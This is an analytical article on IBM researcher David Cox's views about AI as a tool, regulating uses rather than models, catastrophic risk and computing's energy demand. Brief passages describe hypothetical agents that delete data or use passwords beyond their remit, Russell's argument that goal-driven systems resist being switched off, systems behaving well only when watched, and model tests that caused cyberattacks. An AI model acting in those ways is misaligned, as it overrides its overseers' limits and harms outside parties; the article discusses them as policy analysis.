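# David Cox on AI regulation, AI risk and smaller models

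## Who is David Cox, and why does he describe AI as a tool?

David Cox is a neuroscientist and vice president for AI models at IBM Research, where his teams build the Granite language models. He is also IBM's director of a joint laboratory with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In interviews, an essay and two testimonies to the US Congress, he has argued that AI is a tool, a new kind of software, and that builders and lawmakers should treat it as one. His positions on regulation, catastrophic risk and model size are all based on that premise.

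### Career

Cox studied at Harvard, earned his doctorate at MIT and returned to Harvard as a professor, with appointments in computer science, molecular and cellular biology, and brain science. According to his official biography, IBM Research's *David D. Cox*, his Harvard laboratory started two widely used open-source software projects: Hyperopt, which searches for good settings for training a model, and Triton, a framework for fast calculation on graphics processors, now called OpenAI Triton. He also co-founded several companies, including DeepHealth, a medical-imaging firm that RadNet later bought.

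In 2017 IBM committed $240 million over ten years to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and Cox became its first IBM director. He explained in IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT* that AI research was already moving towards industry because of the resources it needed, and that he preferred a bridge between academia and industry to leaving academia altogether. In April 2026 IBM and MIT added quantum computing to the lab's programme and renamed it the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. They announced the change in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026). Cox remains co-director with Aude Oliva of MIT. MIT Physics's copy of the announcement gives his title as "vice president of AI Foundations", which differs from the one on his IBM page.

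### His main statements

Most of his public argument sits in eight statements, and he spoke more freely in some than in others.

- **September 2023.** An interview with the journalist Jacob Goldstein on Smart Talks with IBM, a podcast that IBM produces with outside partners. The talk is conversational, but the programme is the company's own.
- **2024.** A talk at VB Transform, a business technology conference. VentureBeat published a report of it with quotations.
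- **March 2025.** Two press interviews at HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas, both unscripted. Ian Krietzberg recorded a long one for the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*; the other is a short article, Tech Brew's *Why IBM is focused on small language models*.
- **July 2025.** Written testimony to a Senate banking subcommittee: Cox (2025), in *Testimony of David Cox*.
- **September 2025.** Written testimony to a House financial services subcommittee: Cox (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. David Cox*.
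- **New Year 2026.** A signed essay on his hopes for the year in the newsletter *The Batch*: Cox, in *Open Source Wins by David Cox*.
- **May 2026.** The interview about the renamed laboratory, which IBM Research conducted and published itself.

The two testimonies are company documents. Cox appeared for IBM, much of the text is phrased as "at IBM, we believe", and the policy recommendations in July and September are nearly the same. The podcast with Krietzberg is the fullest source for the tool argument and the one where he sounds least like a spokesman. Its transcript is machine-generated and has errors, such as "tool-less" where he evidently said "tools" and "digital cop" where he meant "digital god". The transcript is therefore a safer guide to his overall reasoning than to his exact words.

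### What the terms mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. During training, it predicts a piece of text it has not seen, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. A model may have billions of parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has.

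An LLM learns from text that nobody has to label by hand, and Cox treated this as the major change when he spoke to Goldstein. Older systems learned to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures that people had labelled one at a time. He estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the effort in deploying an AI system went into labelled data, and developers had to start again for the next task. An LLM learns the general patterns of a language once, and a developer can then adapt it to a particular job with a few examples or a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary words. Cox told the senators that the result was like a Swiss Army knife.

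An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Cox complained at VB Transform that users of many such models get "a sort of bag of numbers" and no account of where the numbers came from. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much looser. It refers to AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Cox's complaint about AGI starts with this looseness. He told Krietzberg that people chase AGI without first defining it.

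### How IBM earns money from AI

His views fit his employer's business closely. IBM (2026) reported revenue of $17.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which software brought in $7.8 billion, consulting $5.3 billion and infrastructure, including mainframe computers, $3.7 billion. The company publishes no separate figure for AI. In a Chinese financial report, 鲍 (2026) writes that IBM's finance chief, James Kavanaugh, put AI-related work at about 30 percent of consulting revenue. That is roughly $1.6 billion for the quarter, according to 鲍, who warns that such projects include a good deal of ordinary data and software work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a broader company measure, the "book of business" in generative AI, had passed $12.5 billion by May.

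Much of what IBM sells is used alongside AI models. *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) lists products including watsonx, a platform for AI in companies; Bob, which helps people write software; HashiCorp's systems for identity and access; and Red Hat's OpenShift, on which firms run applications in their own data centres or in the cloud. IBM's current Granite models are free to download. SiliconANGLE (2026) described IBM as more an integrator than a builder of foundation models, the general models on which others build. A customer who expects one giant model from another company to do everything has less need for IBM's products. This is a reason to want support for Cox's view from outside IBM, though it isn't evidence against his view.

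### Why a tool can have a specification

Cox told Krietzberg that LLMs handle language fluently but are quite unreliable, with mistakes that look surprisingly right. He recalled on Smart Talks with IBM that when he asked ChatGPT for a biography of himself, it began accurately but then described him as British, with degrees and awards to match. People tend to mistake fluency for intelligence, and he pointed to Eliza, an early chatbot that did little more than turn users' statements into questions but still persuaded some people that its makers had solved intelligence. His caution reflects his first career, in which he spent close to ten years at Harvard trying to reverse-engineer brains. He thinks neuroscientists are useful in AI partly because experimental work trains them not to fool themselves.

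People who believe an AI model is superintelligent lower their guard in the wrong places. Treating it as software leads them to ask what it is for. They can then work out the requirements for that purpose, and use them to decide which errors are tolerable and what checks to put around the model. One such check is a guardrail model, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs.

One job Cox mentioned in 2023 is summarising a customer's earlier phone complaint for the next employee who takes the call. A company could require that the summary state the complaint and add nothing the customer did not say. It could test the system on a thousand old calls, count the failures, and decide whether that rate is acceptable when an error would irritate a customer. The same failure rate would rule the system out for summarising a patient's drug allergies. Cox values this method because, in either case,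 someone can explain why a system is not ready to use.

Then he asked what the requirements would be for a "digital god", which is, according to Krietzberg, a name that people at some AI companies use for the all-capable machine they hope to build. He did not know where one would start, or how anyone would know that the work was finished. (The same reasoning supports his case for regulating uses.)

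Cox accepts that an AI system can be very flexible rather than limited to one narrow task, so long as people have a clearer picture of what it is for. This concession weakens the contrast a little. Employers hire people without a full specification, and manage the risk with trial periods, supervision and limits on what a newcomer may sign. A very general system might earn trust in a similar way, job by job. Cox's argument is strong against building something with no stated purpose, but much weaker against a general system that its owners test for each job before they rely on it, and he would probably not want to press it there.

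Cox calls AI a tool, but he expects it to be transformative. He imagines each person doing ten times what they can do today, just as a backhoe multiplied what one labourer could dig.

### Two paths

In both HumanX interviews, Cox described a choice between two directions for AI. "There's a little bit of a fork in the road," he told Tech Brew. One is towards AGI, a single all-powerful, all-knowing model. In the other, companies write applications that use models to work with data they could not use before, such as scanned documents and other unstructured text and images. Developers of these applications call on models for reproducible, controllable behaviour, whereas today's users chat with a "little homunculus in a box".

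He gave Krietzberg a more personal reason. He was not sure he wanted everything that comes with human intelligence, particularly "an independent entity with its own goals". He wanted tools, like those people have made since someone first picked up a rock and hit something with it. He thought none of the hard problems he cares about needs AGI, and he called the AGI story a distraction.

Cox combines three different claims here. He does not want an independent entity, a preference that many people who expect AGI share. He also makes a good engineering claim, that software is easier to specify and check. Finally, he predicted that a lot of the progress would come on the software path, but neither his preference nor the engineering claim gives much support to that forecast.

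### What prompting lacks, and Mellea

By May 2026 Cox had a more exact account of what "software" ought to mean. He told IBM Research that software has principles: "consistency, encapsulation, abstraction, and formal guarantees". Consistency means that the same call behaves the same way each time. Encapsulation separates each part's inner workings from the other parts, so an engineer can repair one without disturbing the rest. Abstraction lets a programmer use a part without knowing how it works, and a formal guarantee is a provable statement about what a part will or will not do. A developer whose "program" is a prompt loses all four. Cox added that developers cannot even move a prompt from one LLM to another with confidence, because no one can specify how the two models differ.

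If nobody can specify an LLM, then an LLM alone is not yet software in Cox's sense, and the specification has to be written for the application around it. *Generative Computing and the Future of AI Software Development*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk on IBM's research, attributes the difficulty to the way a model's abilities are spread over billions of parameters, with no natural way to isolate one piece of behaviour and verify it.

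IBM's answer is Mellea, an open-source Python library. A programmer writes ordinary code that calls a function. To run the function, Mellea may prompt a model or switch on an adapter, a small add-on that IBM has trained for one job. It then converts the output into a form the rest of the program can use. Cox gives the example of a function that checks whether the answer about to go to a user is a hallucination, meaning something the model made up. In PyPI's *Mellea*, the library's developers describe the LLM call as the unreliable part of every AI system. Their remedy is to state requirements that the program can verify and to retry automatically.

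One of the adapters checks whether an answer meets a list of constraints. According to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*, a small Granite model scored 51 percent on this task with careful prompting alone and 84 percent with the adapter. These scores are for balanced accuracy, on which random guessing gets 50 percent. The adapter makes the check useful, but it still gets about one case in six wrong, so a program that retries until the check passes will sometimes stop at a bad answer. In the same article, IBM Research writes of a "reliable, deterministic programming function". That may be a fair description of the output's format, but for the output's truth Mellea offers a measured error rate. Cox asked for this in 2025, but it is well short of the formal guarantees he spoke of in 2026.

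### The objection from agents

The word "tool" is hardest to apply to agents, which are models that developers connect to other software and give a goal, leaving the model to choose the steps. Agents now pursue long tasks with little supervision. "Tool" may therefore be a better description of what Cox wants people to build than of what they are building.

Cox's partial answer is that an agent's goal comes from its user, so it is not the independent entity he said he did not want, and that a system that acts for hours needs limits more than a chatbot does. Both points are true, but specifying the result leaves the means open. A company can require that a repaired program pass its tests, and the agent may still achieve that by deleting data or using a password it should not have touched. Specifying a long task properly also requires a list of what the agent must not do along the way, and that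 list has no obvious end. This is a milder form of the problem Cox raised about the digital god.

Cox's IBM colleagues Fulton and Strobelt observe in *Introduction to Generative Computing*, a December 2025 workshop, that agent frameworks hand control to the LLM and produce systems that are hard to debug. They present Mellea as a way to give control back to the developer. IBM's *AI transforms how work gets done* calls the 2025 agent landscape "the wild west" and predicts that generative AI will mature in 2026.

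Yet IBM is also building AI agents. In its roadmap for 2026, under the heading "AI becomes software", IBM promises that all its major products will adopt agentic systems. For 2028, it expects AI to write code that orchestrates its own operation. IBM already sells a system to register agents, authorise them and revoke their access. Kovar reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told analysts in October that companies need to know "who each agent is, what authority it has", which managers also ask about staff. These controls sit outside the model, where Cox would put them, but they limit what an agent can reach and do not specify what it will do. In the same week's results, Krishna said that clients were "now deploying Super Intelligence", whereas Cox had told Krietzberg in March 2025 that people do not need "some super intelligent whatever" for every little task.

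## Why does he want to regulate the uses of AI and not the models?

A company can write a specification for a call summary but not for a general model, and Cox wants the law to make the same distinction between uses and models. "We should regulate the use, not the technology intrinsically," he told Krietzberg. He used healthcare as an example. Its decisions are high-risk because lives depend on them, so regulators should keep and update their existing frameworks.

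Cox favors use-based regulation. Model-based regulation imposes requirements on a model or its developer before anyone uses the model for a particular purpose, often once the model passes a threshold of size or computing power. The strictest version is a licensing regime, which requires developers to get government permission to train or release certain models.

### One model, two jobs

Cox gave the Senate and House panels the same example in 2025. He told the senators that a model that summarises companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission should face different rules from one that trades autonomously. He did not say what the rules would be, but existing securities law is a fair guide.

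Suppose a broker uses one LLM both to summarize filings and to place trades. A bad summary may mislead an analyst, but the analyst can still check the filing. The broker already has to supervise what its staff send to clients, even if software wrote it, so it would probably check a sample of summaries against the filings and keep records. A trading error does its damage before anyone can review it. The SEC's market access rule therefore requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to block erroneous or oversized orders before they arrive. The broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC, without needing a general law about software, later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

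California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a model-based law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer owes the same duties whether a broker uses the model to summarise filings or to trade, and the broker owes none.

| | Use-based rule: summaries | Use-based rule: trading | Model-based rule (SB 53): either job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sending text to clients | Direct access to an exchange | Training above 10^26 operations |
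| Who bears the duty | The broker | The broker | The model's developer |
| Main duties | Supervise staff, keep records, avoid misleading clients | Block bad orders in advance, certify the controls yearly | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also publish a safety framework |
| Who enforces | The SEC and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body | The SEC and FINRA | California's attorney general |

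Use-based rules can be strict, and can require a licence for a particular activity. Brokers, for example, must register before they can trade for anyone, and FINRA requires the people who design a member firm's trading algorithms to qualify as securities traders.

Cox also told both panels that duties should match each organisation's role. A broker can test summaries but cannot see how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know that a customer has connected its model to an exchange. Each should be responsible for what it can control. This is sensible, but it goes beyond regulating only the uses of AI, because developers would have duties too. Apart from transparency, he has not said what those duties would be.

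He relies on existing agencies for enforcement. In September 2025, the House subcommittee's chairman, Bryan Steil, asked whether AI needed a new regulatory regime. Cox and another witness answered that guardrails could be added around the existing framework, which Congress could change as needed, according to *House Financial Services Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI* (2025), a summary from MFDF, a forum for mutual fund directors. One such change, a bill from Senator Mike Rounds, was before the Senate panel in July. PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services* says the bill would let financial firms test AI tools without fear of sanctions if they met requirements on transparency, safety and national security.

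Bank examiners already know how to recognize a bad loan, which gives them an advantage over a new agency. But they may not know how to measure an LLM's part in one, and a use-based rule is only as effective as the test it relies on. When Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Cox in July which metrics would show that AI was improving market oversight, he said that evaluation was among the hardest parts of AI and that each industry would have to work it out with government.

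According to MFDF, Daniel Gorfine, a witness at the September hearing, pointed out that regulation also falls harder on small firms such as community banks, which struggle to pay for compliance. This is true of use-based rules too. If a thousand banks rely on the same model, each has to look for the same defect, and the smallest are least likely to find it. Checking the model once, at the developer, would be cheaper, and Cox's appeal to roles allows for that.

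### Licensing and the fear of capture

IBM had taken this position before Cox argued for it in public. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license AI models above a threshold of capability and could revoke those licences. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for rules on uses. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) told the senators that people can build a desk or an aeroplane with the same wrench, and that the rules for those products do not start from the wrench. She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, such as credit applications and law enforcement, with compulsory impact assessments.

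IBM did not oppose a new agency outright. Senator Cory Booker pressed Montgomery on whether Congress should try to design "the right tailored agency". In American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks*, she answers "So, yes" after saying that Congress should make sure it has the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand emerging risks.

IBM rejected a licensing regime in December 2023. Cox did not mention licences to Krietzberg or in his written testimony, but he criticized the reasoning that can lead to them. He told Krietzberg that if people say AI is so dangerous that only a few can control it, the result can be regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to their advantage. He gave laws that restrict AI "above a certain size" as one example of what looks like capture.

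This could happen in two ways. Compliance has fixed costs, which a rich company can spread over more customers than a start-up can. A licence might also require the developer to control how people use its model, which nobody who publishes an open-weight model can promise. The second danger seems more serious to me because it could end open release even if no law banned it. Size thresholds are a weaker example than Cox suggests. They are meant to exempt small developers, and SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such thresholds would protect the leaders mainly from rivals that had almost caught up.

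Cox made the positive case for open models in his New Year essay, *Open Source Wins*, where he wrote that it is important that nobody owns AI and that it does not represent "the values of only one company". He compared some AI developers to Microsoft in the 1990s, which he said gave away copies of Windows in developing markets to keep out Linux, the open-source operating system. He said large developers released "so-called open models" without disclosing their training data or methods, and capped how much revenue users could earn from them. Open models are easier to adapt and inspect than closed ones, and a customer who builds on a closed model risks depending on one supplier for critical infrastructure.

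All this is a good reason to keep the market open, but it doesn't show that the law should regulate uses. Rules on uses would do nothing to stop one company from owning the best model, and competition law or public support for open models would address that problem more directly. The essay does explain why Cox worries so much about rules that would make open release difficult.

### The question about training data

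Cox's transparency proposal fits awkwardly with his preference for regulating uses. In July 2025 he recommended that companies be able to answer "What data was used to train this model?", along with what decisions the model influenced and what safeguards were in place. The last two questions concern how a model is used, but the first concerns the model itself, and a bank using the model can't answer it unless the developer has disclosed the data. Montgomery was more direct in 2023, saying that the law should require developers to disclose it.

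By September the question had become "Can I test my model for accuracy?" Cox kept the other two questions, added regulators to those who must be able to answer, and replaced "should" with "must". Other passages changed similarly. In July he told the senators that few LLM builders were fully forthcoming about their data and that firms must understand exactly what data underpins their models. In September he said that firms should have confidence in their models and be able to verify them.

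The new question suits a use-based approach better, because a bank can test a model on its own cases without the developer's help. It also gives something up. A test on past loan applications may show that a model is accurate on average and still miss that its training data included the test answers, or private records the bank has no right to use. Cox had not abandoned the subject. He still told the House panel that regulators need confidence in where a model's data came from, and in the New Year essay he argued that open development solves the problem of poisoned training data, "because everyone knows what the training sets were". (Knowing the sources of trillions of words is not the same as having checked them, so "solves" is too strong.)

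The European Union has already made answering his July question a legal duty for developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of their training data. Most developers must also keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models the information they need.

### What a compute threshold measures

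Cox objects to laws triggered by size, but SB 53 and the AI Act count training operations, which depend on more than size. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six. A model with 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens of text comes to

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 operations,

about 170 times below the Californian threshold.

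The problem with a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 still applies to a company that has trained even one model above that threshold, so Anthropic may be covered. But a strong new model below the threshold doesn't require a release report. The law does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

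Kaplan's figures are the best evidence for Cox's complaint about thresholds, but they are evidence only against one measure, not against regulating models. In 2023, Altman proposed a threshold based on capability. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

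Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed a way to avoid the measurement problem. The law would regulate large developers as organisations, using a criterion such as their spending on AI research and development to decide which ones it covers. It could then govern how a company secures its models and uses them internally, regardless of which model is currently the strongest. Finance, the sector Cox was testifying about, is partly regulated this way. Supervisors examine a bank's capital and management as well as its individual loans.

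In IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026), Krishna, IBM's chief executive, singles out Europe as the one place whose rules are heavy enough to hold innovation back. He does not distinguish Europe's rules on models from its other rules. Much of the AI Act regulates uses, and it has its own list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring, so a complaint about Europe as a whole is partly a complaint about the kind of regulation IBM recommends.

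### Dangers that come before a regulated use

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear whether the model was better at finding them. The model was dangerous whether or not a bank or hospital adopted it. Under purely use-based rules Anthropic could have released it to everyone, and the law would not have applied until somebody misused it.

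The restriction was voluntary, and it confirms one of Cox's fears, since a single company decided who could have a powerful tool. I think this is an argument for public rules about such decisions, and it is hard to see how rules on uses alone could provide them.

Open weights widen the gap. A bank supervisor can examine a bank that runs a downloaded model, but no sector regulator supervises a criminal who downloads the same file. Hacking is already a crime, and prosecuting it is a kind of use-based regulation, but prosecution comes after the damage is done and often cannot reach an attacker abroad. The developer cannot recall the file either. Khawam (2026) starts from this loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and asks where government can still intervene.

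IBM has conceded that developers cannot control a model once they release its weights. In July 2026 it was one of the 25 initial signers of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against prohibiting open-weight models. The letter, which Gibson (2026) reprinted in *Tech leaders clash over open source AI*, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. This is a serious reply where defenders can act in time, but a small hospital with old software may not be able to.

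Harm can also arise before release. In the summer of 2026, companies' tests of unreleased models led to cyberattacks on outside organisations. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the law should therefore cover development. They call the media's attention to human extinction distracting, much as Cox might, so their case does not rest on the narrative he distrusts. Cox could reply that testing a model with access to other software is itself a use. That would be consistent with regulating uses and not models, but a regulator would then be supervising a developer at work on its model, before any customer had a purpose for it.

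The US government began acting on AI models before this argument was settled. Lambert and Xu (2026) recount in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that by June 2026 the president had signed an order on reviewing AI models and the government had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced ones. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little notice. Because there was no general federal law on models, developers had no settled procedure when the government intervened.

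Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The power to block training comes close to the licensing Altman proposed in 2023. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

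The charge of regulatory capture is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a new rival can, but it would also face the costs and delays, and the delays would hold back whichever company was ahead. To support the charge, a critic would need to identify which duties keep rivals out without reducing risk.

### What IBM gains

Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen said companies influence policy by setting the agenda. On that view, a company that asks Congress to avoid "unduly burdensome regulation", as Cox did for IBM in July 2025, deserves as much scrutiny as one that asks for licences.

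IBM has a commercial interest in use-based rules. They place the main duties on banks, insurers and hospitals, which are IBM's customers and then need the testing, records and monitoring that IBM sells. A size-based law would also favor IBM by burdening its larger rivals first, since IBM's small models would probably fall far below the thresholds, but it wouldn't put those duties on IBM's customers. IBM also needs a supply of open-weight models, its own and other people's, to install and manage. Krishna expects such models to process 80 percent of all tokens within three to five years, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026).

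The July letter fits this interest. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of the first signers sells access to a closed frontier model. But by early August, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies, including OpenAI, which does sell such access.

Cox's recommendations diverge from IBM's advantage on training data. His essay cites a score of 95 percent for IBM on Stanford's transparency index, 23 points ahead of the runner-up. A strict duty to disclose training data would have burdened IBM much less than its competitors, yet he dropped the question between July and September.

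Krishna has since accepted some scrutiny of models themselves. In PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Calls for AI Regulation That Protects Innovation* (2026), he says existing rules already cover AI in banking, healthcare and telecoms, but he does not oppose government reviews of models for national security. He asks that the reviews take days or weeks and not turn into "a bloated bureaucracy".

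## How does he weigh present harms against talk of catastrophe?

Cox is wary of rules on models partly because he doubts the fears behind them. In March 2025 he told Krietzberg that there was something "distracting" about the AGI narrative and that some of the safety concerns it produces were "wild". Krietzberg listed existing harms, including biased training data, water use and misinformation, and said the threat of superintelligence sometimes seemed convenient. Cox declined to comment on anyone's motives, but he found it "suspicious at some level" when people point away from one problem and towards another that is "science fiction". He used the Terminator films as shorthand for the fear that an AI system might get loose.

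He also conceded that a view which feels fringe is "somewhat mainstream actually in the AI field". That is accurate, since hundreds of researchers and executives, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement in 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cox did not mention catastrophe in either testimony, and his 2026 essay and interview are mainly about open models and software, so his conversation with Krietzberg is the main record of his view.

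### Implausible, distracting or disarming

Calling a scenario science fiction amounts to saying it won't happen. Cox gave no argument for this claim and no probability, though others in his field have given probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future. Such estimates are guesses, and nobody has a record of forecasting events of this kind. But people can use even a guess to weigh catastrophe against a present harm such as a leak of customer records, which they can't do with the label "science fiction."

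He also did not address the technical case for loss of control, which does not depend on robots or malice. Developers do not write a model's goals by hand. They reward behaviour they like, and the model may learn a goal that matches theirs in training but differs elsewhere. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. A capable enough system might also behave well only while people are watching.

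Each step is open to dispute. Models may never hold stable goals, or developers may catch the bad behaviour while the systems are still weak. Cox may believe either, but he didn't say so to Krietzberg. He did say that people could fill encyclopedias with what they don't know about how AI systems work, which makes it odd to be confident about what those systems will never do.

He does give a proper argument for a different claim, that people who believe they are talking to a superintelligence check its work less. This is persuasive, but it concerns people who think today's AI is brilliant. Someone who fears a future system has no special reason to trust a current chatbot with a tax return. The argument is therefore much stronger against companies that advertise their products as nearly superhuman than against researchers who warn about superhuman systems.

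### Do people stop worrying about ordinary harms?

The remaining claim is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from practical problems. Cox suggested one way such talk could do damage, regulatory capture, but gave no evidence that it had diverted anyone's attention.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, which PNAS published in April 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate harms such as bias, or stressed its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

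Headlines about catastrophe made respondents more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which already worried them much more. This suggests that fear of extinction does not use up a fixed supply of public worry.

However, Senate committees have limited hearing days and laboratories have limited budgets, so one subject can displace another there even if voters care about both. Cox was complaining about the debate in his field and in policy, which the experiments did not measure. One could test his complaint by counting hearings, bills and research grants before and after the warnings of 2023. For now, there is good evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms, but Cox offered nothing that tests whether it distracts institutions.

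### The harms he names

When he spoke to Krietzberg, Cox was most concerned with how people misjudge machines. He said people expect intelligence to come "all in one package", so they miss false statements in well-written text. The chatbot Eliza impressed people at first, but once they grew used to it, they thought it ridiculous to claim that its makers had solved intelligence. Cox worries that with a new system, nobody can be sure whether the first impression or the later one is right.

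Something similar happens when a program writes "I" and the reader starts to think of it as a "you". Cox doubted that the first person was a problem in itself, but was more uneasy about giving a program a gender. He suggested always labelling AI as AI, and thought schools might teach diligence about it, as his children's school teaches them to see through advertisements. He disliked the way developers now program agents through role-play, and asked, "What are we doing here?" One prompt he had seen promised the model a million dollars for success, and another ended with the dying android's speech from *Blade Runner* so that the agent would pass on its information properly.

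California has since required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI where a reasonable user might think otherwise. Disclosure can prevent impersonation, but it may do little about misplaced trust. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote Eliza, recalled that his secretary had watched him build it for months and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Cox partly admits the difficulty when he says that he has whole conversations with his dog, though he is quite sure she doesn't understand them.

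The risks Cox listed for Congress were more corporate. They included secret training data and the loss of customer data. A bank employee, for example, might paste a client's file into a cloud chatbot, sending it to a vendor whose security the bank hasn't checked. Cox told senators that a number of companies had banned some of these services for that reason. Samsung did so in 2023 after staff uploaded source code to ChatGPT.

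Cox thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but he has said surprisingly little about bias, one of the best documented of those harms. He doesn't mention it in either written testimony, although he was addressing panels that oversee finance, where a biased model can keep someone from getting a loan. Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Confront Benefits of AI in Finance and Insurance Markets* (2025) lists bias and hallucination in a paragraph about Cox's warnings, but it is unclear whether he raised them. In the podcast, it was Krietzberg who brought up bias.

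### Could computing outgrow the world's energy?

Cox warned both panels that larger models use more power and could strain infrastructure. In July he added that, "by some estimates", computing was on track to use more than the world's whole energy budget by 2040. He repeated the projection to the House in September in softer words, and named no source either time.

It almost certainly comes from the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), an industry research consortium. Semiconductor Engineering's *Running Out Of Energy?* explains that a 2015 report by the SRC and the Semiconductor Industry Association had already arrived at the same year, working from a benchmark amount of energy per bit. The SRC's chief scientist presented a newer version at a webinar where a scientist from IBM Research also spoke. In March 2022 an MIT professor, Bilge Yildiz, repeated it at a workshop that Cox's own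 laboratory co-hosted, according to Schorow's *How can we reduce the carbon footprint of global computing?* (2022). This is a likely but unproven route into the testimony.

The method is simple enough to check. Zhirnov (2021), in *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, compared how many instructions processors carried out between 1971 and 2019 with how many bits they switched to do so, and found roughly that

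instructions per second = k × (bits switched per second)^(2/3),

where k is a constant. To carry out 1,000 times as many instructions, then, processors must switch 1,000^(3/2), or about 32,000, times as many bits. Zhirnov projected the growth of the world's computing forward on this relation. At the energy each bit then took, about 10^-16 joules, demand overtakes the world's energy production around 2040.

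Zhirnov meant the projection as a reason to change course. He wrote that growth "may be not sustainable" and asked for designs more than a million times as efficient, in a presentation that also called for triple the federal funding for chip research. Another part of the webinar covered graphics processors and specialised chips, which delay reaching the limit because they need fewer switched bits for the same work. The projection also predates ChatGPT and covers all computing, whereas Cox used it in a passage about the size of LLMs.

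Current figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) are far below that path. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. Their 2025 use was 1.7 percent of the world total, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. For 2035, the scenarios in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) range from about 700 to just over 1,700 TWh, at most about 4.4 percent of electricity.

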